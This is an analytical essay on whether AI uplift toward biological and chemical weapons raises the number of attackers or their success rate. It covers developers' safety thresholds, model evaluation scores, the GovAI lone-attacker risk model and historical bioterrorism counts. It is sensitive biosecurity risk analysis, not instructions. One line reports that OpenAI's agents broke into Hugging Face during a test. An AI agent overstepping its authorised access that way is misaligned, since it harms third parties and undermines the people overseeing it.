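# Does AI uplift raise the number of attackers or their success rate?

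## Novice-uplift thresholds and the two ways AI could raise the risk

AI uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, beyond what they could do with other tools such as the internet. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models pay particular attention to uplift towards biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it will take once a model has them. Each framework includes a novice-uplift threshold, or something close to one, which a model crosses when it could meaningfully help people without specialist training towards a mass-casualty weapon.

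A model beyond that line could raise the risk by leading more people to attempt an attack, or by making the few who would have tried anyway more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person a year tries to build such a weapon and has a 1 per cent chance of success. One AI model leads ten more people to try, each also with a 1 per cent chance. Another model attracts nobody new but raises the original person's chance to 10 per cent. The first model results in an average of 0.11 successful attacks a year and the second in 0.10. These averages are close, but the police would have to deal with eleven plotters who are each very likely to fail in the first case, and one much more capable plotter in the second.

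### Attempts, success and expected harm

An attempt is a sustained effort to carry out an attack, so asking a chatbot an alarming question and then losing interest does not count. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sets the minimum at one month of work in its model of the risk. The success rate is the share of attempts that end in a working attack, and it depends heavily on how an attempt is defined. A looser definition produces many more attempts and a much lower success rate, while the number of attacks stays the same.

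Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over the outcomes. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the lone plotter with a 1 per cent chance represents 10 expected deaths a year (0.01 × 1,000). Ten extra plotters with the same chance raise the figure to 110, and making the one plotter ten times as likely to succeed raises it to 100. These figures are averages, and in most years nobody would die under any of these assumptions.

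OpenAI and Anthropic define "novices" in their thresholds as people with a basic technical education who have never specialised in weapons or the science behind them. This group is smaller than the everyday word suggests. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon be capable of novice uplift, Fortune (2025) explained the term as allowing people "with limited scientific knowledge" to create dangerous weapons, which would include most adults. Any estimate of how many people a model might turn into attackers depends heavily on how many people count as novices.

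### How the developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Because that baseline stays fixed, a new model can count as High even if a rival's public model already offers the same help, so the rating does not measure how much risk one more release would add.

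The harm OpenAI lists for High capability is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors using known threats. OpenAI gives no figure for the likelihood or frequency, and no number of people or probability of success. It does quantify severity elsewhere in the framework, where harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires itself to have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing a High model to the public.

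A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert, rather than a novice, to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it completes the whole production of a threat without human intervention. OpenAI fears that a model at this level could lead to millions of deaths, and commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the rules after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI still sorted its November 2026 models by the High and Critical levels.

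Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets chemical and biological thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety report a developer issues with a model) defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. The web page *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, gives a fuller definition, in which the model must be able to help individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering to create or obtain the weapon and also to deploy it. OpenAI's High level covers only creation. The difference matters because someone who makes a dangerous substance but cannot use it has not carried out a working attack. Anthropic also requires that the weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages",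 but CB-1 specifies neither a number of people nor a success rate.

A model meets the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can functionally replace rare expert talent. The beneficiary is therefore anyone who lacks such an expert, not necessarily a novice. Anthropic (2026) revised the definition in version 3.3 of the policy, effective 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, the earlier description centred on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new test seems harder to meet, because a model can help a team of experts considerably without being able to replace the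 best of them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, classifies people by their resources, not their training. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI. Google's category would include both a well-trained scientist with little money and a small organisation with some money but no scientist. Google expects such actors to gain the most uplift.

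The same version introduced a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for models that create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google is therefore the only one of the three to include expected harm in its thresholds, which it grades by the size of the damage. It doesn't quantify the harm, the number of attackers, or their chance of success.

### Where current models stand

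OpenAI has applied its High label in biology and chemistry since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user. The following month it "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, and in July 2026 it was still "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models that way. Its wording has since become firmer. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that it has "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold. Neither model is labelled Critical in biology, though both are in cybersecurity.

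Much of the evidence behind the label consists of test scores. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model that refuses fewer biological questions and is available only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports its results on a test of hazardous biological knowledge that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI found that the model's most frequent answer over 32 tries was correct for 78.3 per cent of the questions. GPT-6 Astra, which has the same underlying parameters but refused 29.2 per cent of the questions against Rosalind's 9.4, scored 63.3 per cent. Because safety training can hide a model's knowledge in this way, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On that measure GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 per cent,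 above the indicative threshold of 80 for High, and it exceeded the threshold in three of four evaluations. OpenAI cautions that such tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully assess the ability to cause biological harm.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release, including a variant without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

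*CB Threat Models* lists the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Anthropic's September card places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". A newer version followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Ordinary users may therefore have access to much less capability than Anthropic assesses against the threshold.

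Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision and quotes some of the system card's evidence. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports unaided would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which of its ideas were new. thezvi complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

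Google's framework fixes the CBRN levels without listing which Gemini models, if any, have reached them.

### Which route makes the capability dangerous

All these definitions describe help a model can give someone who is already asking for it. OpenAI's definition refers to assisting a novice, and Anthropic's refers to helping a graduate make and deploy a weapon. An evaluator can test whether the model supplies what such a person lacks without knowing how many such people exist or what would make them start. Taken alone, the capability wording fits a rise in attackers' success rate more naturally than a rise in their number.

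The developers are less specific about the harms they attach to the capability. The frequency of attacks is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the success rate, so OpenAI's "likelihood and frequency" would rise if a hundred people began projects they would otherwise never have considered, or if three people who were bound to fail now had a fair chance. Google's "expected harm" is broader because it would also rise if each successful attack killed more people.

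Anthropic comes closest to naming a scarce input. Its September system card calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor" in developing novel weapons. If that is right, a model at CB-2 is dangerous mainly because it could provide the missing expertise to groups that already want a novel weapon, and extra recruits without that expertise would change little. Anthropic's short definition of CB-1, the novice threshold, contains no equivalent claim. The CB-2 claim does not automatically apply to CB-1, because CB-1 concerns known weapons, which require skills that are much less rare.

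Google may take attempts into account later in its process. Once a model has reached a level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and may consider whether past data suggest a high or low likelihood of "attempted misuse". If the likelihood is high, stronger safeguards are necessary. This is a sensible use of the data, although attempted misuse of a model is much broader than an attempted attack, since it includes asking a single forbidden question. The process also treats the number of attempts as background to the decision about safeguards, and leaves open whether the model's own capability would increase that number.

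*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after OpenAI published its current framework, also notes that it is unclear whether the High threshold means enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a relevant degree, for illustration, that is the difference between a hundred people who could make a weapon and a million. OpenAI could settle this by writing a percentage into the definition, but the percentage would only describe how many people would succeed if they tried. Their success would also depend on more than the model's advice, since OpenAI itself noted in 2025 that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Neither the percentage nor a score of 85 per cent on a knowledge test measures how many people would try, and a developer who knew how many would might well word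 the threshold differently.

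## How attempts and success rates combine

The number of successful attacks per year depends on four quantities: how many people could carry one out, how many of them would be willing to, how many attempts they make in a year, and what fraction of those attempts succeed. The phrase "more potential attackers" could refer to any of the first three. It could describe a chemistry teacher who could make a weapon but would never want to, or an angry teenager who tries to make one and fails. An AI model might raise the success rate by improving the teenager's chances, or raise the number of attempts by prompting other people to copy him.

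For a group of people with similar skills and motives, the quantities combine in a simple product:

successful attacks per year = people × willingness rate × success rate

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attempts per year. For example, if one person in a hypothetical group of 10 million starts an attempt each year, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the group carries out a successful attack about once a century. If a population contains very different groups, the total is the sum of each group's rate.

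### Capable people and success rates

The formula has no term for capable people, those who would succeed if they tried. Multiplying the number of people by the success rate first gives their number. In the invented group, 10 million people × 1 per cent gives 100,000 capable people. If one in 10 million of them makes an attempt each year, the result is again one successful attack a century.

Suppose an AI model now raises the success rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The group still makes one attempt a year, but that attempt is more likely to succeed. The same change could be described as 400,000 more people being able to build the weapon, which sounds like an enormous increase in the number of attackers. With the population fixed, only a higher willingness rate would increase the number of attempts.

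The total is also the same whether every member of the group has a 1 per cent chance of success, or one member in a hundred is certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. In either case, someone who knows only that a member of the group has started an attempt should give it a 1 per cent chance of succeeding.

All this holds only if capable members of the group are as likely to try as the rest. If each person has a willingness w to try and a chance of success s, the expected number of attacks is the sum of w × s over everybody. That sum equals the simple formula (people × average w × average s) plus people × the covariance of w and s, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

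Ignoring a link between ability and willingness can greatly distort an estimate of the number of attacks. Suppose that in a population of a million, 10,000 people are capable of an attack and ten will try one this year. If ability and willingness are unrelated, the ten will include 0.1 capable people on average. But the number of attacks could range from zero, if no capable person tries, to ten, if everyone who tries is capable. Likewise, the number of people who become capable thanks to AI is a good guide to the extra risk only if they are about as willing to try as the people who were capable before.

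Some risk calculations leave out willingness, so they estimate the risk per attempt rather than the overall risk. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) divides a biological attack into five steps, from the first idea to delivery, and multiplies the chances of completing each one. It uses accuracy scores from an OpenAI experiment as stand-ins for those chances. In that experiment, 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half using only the internet and half using a chatbot as well. With a hypothetical 100,000 deaths per successful attack, the calculation gives 500 expected deaths per attempt without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

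These figures are expected deaths per attempt, and they imply that the success rate rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. Converting them into deaths per year requires knowing how many attempts are made each year. The chatbot would add 120 expected deaths a year if there were one attempt a decade, and 12,000 if there were ten attempts a year.

The example is an illustration, not evidence that chatbots triple the risk. Walsh notes that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between its two groups, and neither did the RAND Corporation in a similar study. Making a working weapon also takes much more than a good written answer. Walsh warns that the terms multiplied in such a calculation are not independent. For example, a more dangerous pathogen may be harder to obtain and may provoke a stronger public health response, so raising one term can lower another.

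### The GovAI model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built the GovAI model, which includes willingness. It covers "lone wolf" attackers who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti defines a lone wolf as one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes state programmes, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so he suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system of a given ability.

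The model multiplies six factors:

- Actors: the number of people with a given education and enough money to buy the equipment.
- Laboratory success: the share of them who could make a known virus in good working conditions.
- Operational success: the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside a well-run laboratory, including the risk of arrest.
- Radicalization: the willingness rate, or the share who start an attempt in a given year.
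- Escalation: the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- Damages: the number of deaths if it does.

Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of capable people. Multiplying actors by radicalization gives the number of attempts, provided that capable and incapable people within a group are equally likely to be willing. The success rate of an attempt is laboratory success multiplied by operational success, and it already allows for the many people who would give up within a few months.

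Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people, where he can use degree statistics, and for the deaths, where he can use the history of natural pandemics. He rates it as medium for operational success and low for laboratory success, radicalization and escalation. Each of the two ways AI could raise the risk therefore depends on a factor with weak evidence.

He divides the world's potential attackers into three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money. The second group roughly matches the "novices" in the developers' thresholds. The table gives his central values, with arrows where they change in his main AI scenario.

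| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In both columns of the scenario, a released virus has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

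Nobody has measured the success rates directly, so Righetti estimated them from other evidence. For the laboratory rate, he used published judgements, a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and error rates in other skilled work such as surgery and gliding. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. For the operational rate, he looked at past terrorist plots, attempts to assassinate American presidents, and 23 elaborate heists, of which only five failed. He had even weaker evidence for his willingness rates, and he set the PhDs' rate at ten times the graduates'.

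Righetti also tries to avoid the common error of multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. People who get through the laboratory stage are probably unusually able or determined, which should help them with the rest. He therefore estimates operational success only among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and sets it higher than he would for the average member of the group. One of his reviewers found this impossible in practice because the two stages were "too intertwined".

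Dividing people into groups captures part of the link between willingness and ability, because PhDs are both the most capable group and the most willing. A model that treated all 220 million people as one group, with the same total numbers of attempts and capable people, would put the yearly chance of an epidemic at about 0.03 per cent, less than a fifth of the chance with three separate groups. Righetti still has to assume that, within each group, capable people are as willing as everyone else.

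In his summary tables, Righetti labels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but he uses the numbers as the share who get through. He calls them success rates in a more detailed table, which also fits his argument that PhDs would find this stage easier. The value for graduates and others is 26 per cent in most tables, but 33 per cent in the executive summary and 50 per cent in the text. With 33 per cent, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 1.4 per cent a year, and with 50 per cent about 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the values in the table above.

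Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could build and use such a virus at baseline, without any new AI capability. He puts the chance that one of them causes an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year, or about one epidemic every 670 years, and expected deaths at 2,000 a year.

Multiplying Righetti's rounded values gives somewhat higher figures, about 124,000 capable people and 4,000 deaths. He ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each factor at random from its plausible range, and describes the 2,000 deaths as a median. Expected harm is an average, and a few extremely bad outcomes can raise an average well above the median, so the published death figures probably understate expected harm.

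### What changes in the AI scenario

In Righetti's "AI Lab & Ops Coach" scenario, an AI system passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which the system increases the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The second is a planning exercise in which judges give graduates' attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. The estimates assume that the developer has added no safeguards.

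One change in the table, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 11 per cent, comes directly from the first test. The other changes are Righetti's judgements. He doubles the PhDs' laboratory rate, because a system that helps novices would probably help experts a little too, and multiplies the rate for everybody else by ten.

Operational success stays the same, even though the second test is about operations, because Righetti expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people plan, but those who reached this stage would be less capable than before, since many would have got through the laboratory work only with AI's help.

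He then doubles the willingness of graduates and others, but not of PhDs. This change does not follow from either test. He explains in a footnote that more people might try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances, but he offers no data on how many.

With all the changes, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise in the yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 expected deaths. These figures are closer to the reviewers' estimates than to Righetti's.

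The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, even with the extra willingness. The number of capable PhDs just doubles, from about 20,000 to 40,000, so nearly all the newly capable people come from the less willing groups. Even after Righetti doubles those groups' willingness, a graduate is only a fifth as likely as a PhD to try, and someone in the third group a fifteenth as likely. The elevenfold rise in capable people is accurate, but it overstates the increase in risk.

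A second scenario adds an AI system that can help find new viruses with epidemic potential. The number of capable people and their willingness stay the same, but Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30 per cent and the average death toll to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3 per cent, while expected deaths rise to 52,000. Nearly all of that increase in deaths comes from the harm done by each attack, which neither the number of attempts nor their success rate measures.

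### Splitting the rise between the two routes

Righetti does not say how much of the rise in his main scenario comes from willingness and how much from success. To estimate the split, one can take his rounded values, change the willingness rates and the success rates separately, and multiply again. The results below show the yearly chance of an epidemic and differ slightly from his simulations.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
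|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Higher willingness only | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Higher success only | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.10% | 0.69% |
| Both | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |

Higher success alone would multiply the baseline risk by about four, and higher willingness alone would raise it by a quarter. Together they multiply it by seven. Most of the rise in this scenario would therefore happen without new attackers.

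The willingness assumption still matters. Doubling novices' willingness today adds only 0.04 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic, because almost all the newcomers would fail. If AI has already made novices more capable, the same doubling adds 0.45 points. Willingness therefore accounts for either 4 or 46 per cent of the rise, depending on which change is counted first. Neither figure is more correct, because about 0.41 points of the increase occur only when both changes happen together. Someone who rejected Righetti's footnote but accepted everything else would put the chance of an epidemic in the scenario at 0.69 per cent instead of 1.14.

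In the AI scenario, the largest source of risk also shifts from PhDs to science graduates. PhDs account for about 74 per cent of the baseline risk, and a table of intermediate results in Righetti's report implies a similar 70 per cent. With AI, their share falls to 21 per cent, although the absolute risk from them doubles. Science graduates account for about 60 per cent of the risk in that scenario.

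If the willingness rates apply to everyone in each group, the baseline values imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. Public records show far fewer, though Righetti suspects they miss many. Three-quarters of the estimated attempts come from the third group, whose members succeed about once in 4,000 tries. PhDs make about one attempt every 22 years, less than 2 per cent of the total, but account for most of the risk because 13 per cent of their attempts succeed.

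In the AI scenario, the number of attempts doubles to about 5.2 a year, and the average success rate rises from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. Without new attackers, the average would have reached 1.3 per cent. The newcomers lower it because they come from the two less skilled groups, but they still add to the total risk, so the average success rate can fall even as the danger grows. A police force that counted only plots would see that they had doubled but miss that the chance of an epidemic had risen sevenfold.

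### Changing one factor at a time

Righetti also recalculated expected deaths after changing only the baseline values for science graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their willingness to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings them above 100,000.

Within a group, doubling willingness has the same effect as doubling the success rate. Willingness appears more powerful in this test because Righetti changed it by much more, raising it more than thirtyfold (from 0.03 to 1 per million) while raising success tenfold (from 1 to 10 per cent). The test mainly shows how strongly the two interact, since both increases together multiply the graduates' contribution by more than 300.

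Righetti concludes that ignoring such interactions could lead to "a large underestimate of the total risk". This is true if the factors do rise together, but the model cannot establish that they do. He chose the willingness rates in these tests himself, so they are not evidence that greater capability would attract so many more people. A rate of one per million is more than three times the top of his own plausible range for graduates.

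### How uncertain the estimates are

Righetti gives a 90 per cent credible interval for each result, the range in which he thinks the true value lies with 90 per cent probability. The intervals are very wide:

| | Baseline | AI Lab & Ops Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 23,000 to 405,000 | 206,000 to 4.87 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Expected deaths per year | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

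The baseline risk could be 1.4 per cent, which is higher than the central estimate of 1.05 per cent for the AI scenario. This does not mean that AI might make no difference, because many of the uncertain factors, such as the chance of escalation and the PhDs' willingness, are the same in both columns. If willingness is much higher than Righetti thinks, it is probably higher with and without AI, so the ratio between the two columns changes much less than the numbers in them. One can therefore be quite unsure how large the risk is but more confident that AI would make it several times larger.

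Willingness is among the least certain inputs. Righetti's interval for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a hundredfold range. He names this uncertainty and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic as the two main causes of the wide range in the baseline results. His interval for graduates' laboratory success runs from 0.1 to 4 per cent, a fortyfold range.

Eleven reviewers made their own estimates with the same model in March and April 2025. Six were specialists, whom Righetti chose partly because their published views differed. The other five were superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recommended, and Righetti did not know their opinions beforehand. Each reviewer was expected to spend about five hours. They estimated every factor, saw the result the model calculated from their numbers, and could then give a different final answer if they distrusted that result.

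The median reviewer put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1 per cent in the baseline and 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists, taken separately, expected a smaller change than Righetti did. Their median for capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, and their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These numbers don't multiply exactly because each is the median of a separate set of answers, and the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the next.

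The reviewers disagreed a good deal, which the medians do not show. In several cases, two reviewers gave 90 per cent ranges for the same factor that did not overlap. They also disagreed about the change in willingness. One reviewer expected attempts to rise in all groups, perhaps most among science graduates. Another considered raising the willingness rate but decided that it was "too speculative", an objection that two others shared. One commenter did not think an AI system would solve a lone attacker's technical problems, in which case neither route would add much.

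The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is only weak confirmation, because they had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning before making their own. Participants in the larger survey of specialists and superforecasters had not seen his numbers, and their median on the most comparable question rose from about 0.3 per cent to about 2 per cent. Righetti suggests that their figures may be higher than his partly because they also counted laboratory accidents. The increase is again roughly sevenfold, which gives some independent support to the size of the change, but not to how he divides it between willingness and success.

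### When the two routes are interchangeable

When the chance of an attack is small, ten times as many attempts raise it by almost as much as a success rate ten times as high. Ten independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success each have a 9.6 per cent chance of producing at least one attack, compared with 10 per cent for a single attempt with a 10 per cent chance. The expected number of attacks is 0.1 in both cases, and the small difference arises because two or more of the ten attempts might succeed in the same year. In Righetti's model, the total chance of an attack is around 1 per cent a year or lower, so the difference is too small to matter.

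The difference between doubling the success rate and doubling the number of attempts becomes noticeable with larger numbers. If two people try each year and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, doubling the success rate makes two attacks a year certain. Doubling the number of attempts also gives two attacks a year on average, but there is about a 6 per cent chance that all four people fail and the same chance that all four succeed.

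The routes also have different limits. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Since 13 per cent of PhDs' attempts already succeed in the model, even a perfect AI assistant could make their present attempts only about seven and a half times as dangerous. Any greater increase would require more PhDs to try, or each attack to do more harm. Science graduates start from a success rate of 0.26 per cent, so their attempts could become almost 400 times as dangerous with no change in their willingness to attack. After the improvement in the AI scenario, their success rate could still rise another thirty-five-fold.

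The number of attempts is also limited, because unwilling people do not try to attack, however capable they become. If AI made every attempt succeed and attracted nobody new, Righetti's central values would imply about 2.6 successful releases a year, more than 300 times the baseline. After that, only a rise in willingness could produce more attacks. This limit is very uncertain, ranging from about two attempts every three years if all three willingness rates are at the bottom of his credible intervals to 66 a year if all three are at the top.

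## The argument that motivation is the scarce input

People who doubt that AI will lead to a wave of biological attacks often reply that murderous intent is much scarcer than knowledge. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very few people want to kill indiscriminately on a mass scale.
2. Most of those who do prefer simpler weapons, such as guns and bombs.
3. Lack of know-how is not what stops the rest from trying.
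4. Better access to know-how would therefore add few attackers.

The first two premises concern how many people attempt a biological attack today. The conclusion depends on the third premise, which concerns why so few people do. If a thousand people wanted to start an epidemic and held back only because they did not know how, a model that could teach them might add a thousand attackers.

### How often people have tried

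Biological attacks of any kind are rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its main figures from a Gryphon Scientific risk analysis, which lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. It also lists 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015, meaning crimes such as murder or extortion that involve a biological agent but no political aim. Other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Many of the incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

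Serious attempts to obtain a biological weapon are harder to count, because the total depends on which weapons and people qualify. Righetti cites W. Seth Carus, who catalogued the biological plots of the twentieth century and found 14 cases in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon. In eight of those cases, they acquired one. Righetti also cites a University of Maryland database of violent non-state actors, which lists 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 130 involved biological agents.

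Lone individuals account for 48 of the biological cases, all between 1993 and 2024. In 35 of these, the person wanted a toxin, a poison that comes from a living thing and cannot spread from person to person. In the other 13, the person pursued a pathogen, and probably only some of these people would have wanted an epidemic. One reviewer of the GovAI model said that most historical bioterrorists were not trying to kill 10,000 people.

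Righetti also cites a 2022 review by Tin and colleagues for the claim that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen. This is true only if "infectious" means capable of starting an epidemic. Anthrax is an infection, and Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cite a cult that poisoned salad bars with salmonella as an example of how basic such attacks have been.

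In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) identify five "myths" in discussions of synthetic biology, the attempt to make organisms easier to engineer. The fifth is that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They say a myth is not necessarily false, but they object that policymakers take this one for granted when the history of bioterrorism gives reasons to question it. They drew up the list from years of attending scientific and policy meetings, a review of documents and a workshop with 23 participants. These sources are good evidence of what officials and scientists assume, but much weaker evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder, because nobody at those meetings could count them.

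A few people and groups have wanted to kill most or all of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which they say sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, and R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to protect nature by killing most people. The philosopher Émile Torres, whose 2018 study Righetti uses, describes three kinds of belief that could justify such an attack: apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity, and a radical environmentalism that would welcome a population collapse. Torres also found online communities that openly discussed using pathogens and accepted the collateral deaths. Righetti considers only about three of Torres's 15 case studies close to the attackers in his model. These cases are consistent with the first premise, which requires only that such people be very rare.

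### Attempts that never reach the record

All these counts leave out plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. American state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they handle themselves. Only three of the relevant entries in the Maryland database are "proto-plots", or early-stage plans, which Righetti thinks is unrealistically few.

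He illustrates the possible gap with ricin, a poison from castor beans. The public record contains about eight American cases this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him they felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually had the intention, over thirty times as many. If the same factor applied to the 13 lone individuals who pursued a pathogen, there would be about 13 attempts a year instead of one every two or three years.

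The specialists may know of cases they cannot discuss, but their figure is still a guess, and there is little reason to expect the same ratio for viruses. Ricin is one of the simpler biological weapons, and people have mailed it to particular victims. Many of the hidden cases probably involve someone who wanted to kill one person and would never consider starting an epidemic.

If the counts miss many attempts, the first premise is weaker, because more people want to attack than the counts suggest. But hidden attempts are nearly all failures, since an attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss. If there were thirty times as many attempts but no more successes, each attempt would have a far lower chance of success than the public cases imply. More hidden plots would therefore make it more likely that attackers' lack of ability has prevented a catastrophe, which weakens the third premise.

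The motive may also become more common. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and individuals with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. Some studies suggest that news of suicides and public shootings inspires imitators, and a prominent biological attack might do the same. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, and one of the GovAI model's reviewers expected the pandemic to put people off them.

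### Why most attackers choose simpler weapons

Terrorists often want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination can bring it with far less effort than an engineered virus. A contagious disease would also kill the attackers' own supporters. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. A 2013 study by the terrorism researchers Ackerman and Pinson, which Righetti cites, found that lone attackers also tend to keep their plots simple.

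An AI model would change only some of these reasons. Someone who avoids contagious weapons to spare their own side will still avoid them when they become easier to make, but someone who avoids them because they are difficult to make may not. The second premise is a fair description of past attackers, but it predicts the behaviour only of those who had a reason other than difficulty.

It is often hard to tell which reason applied. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and made the nerve gas sarin, which it used in an attack, only after several failed attempts at biological agents such as anthrax. A simple list of incidents would put the cult among the groups that chose a chemical weapon, though nobody can say what it would have used if the biological projects had worked. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001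 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later went ahead with it.

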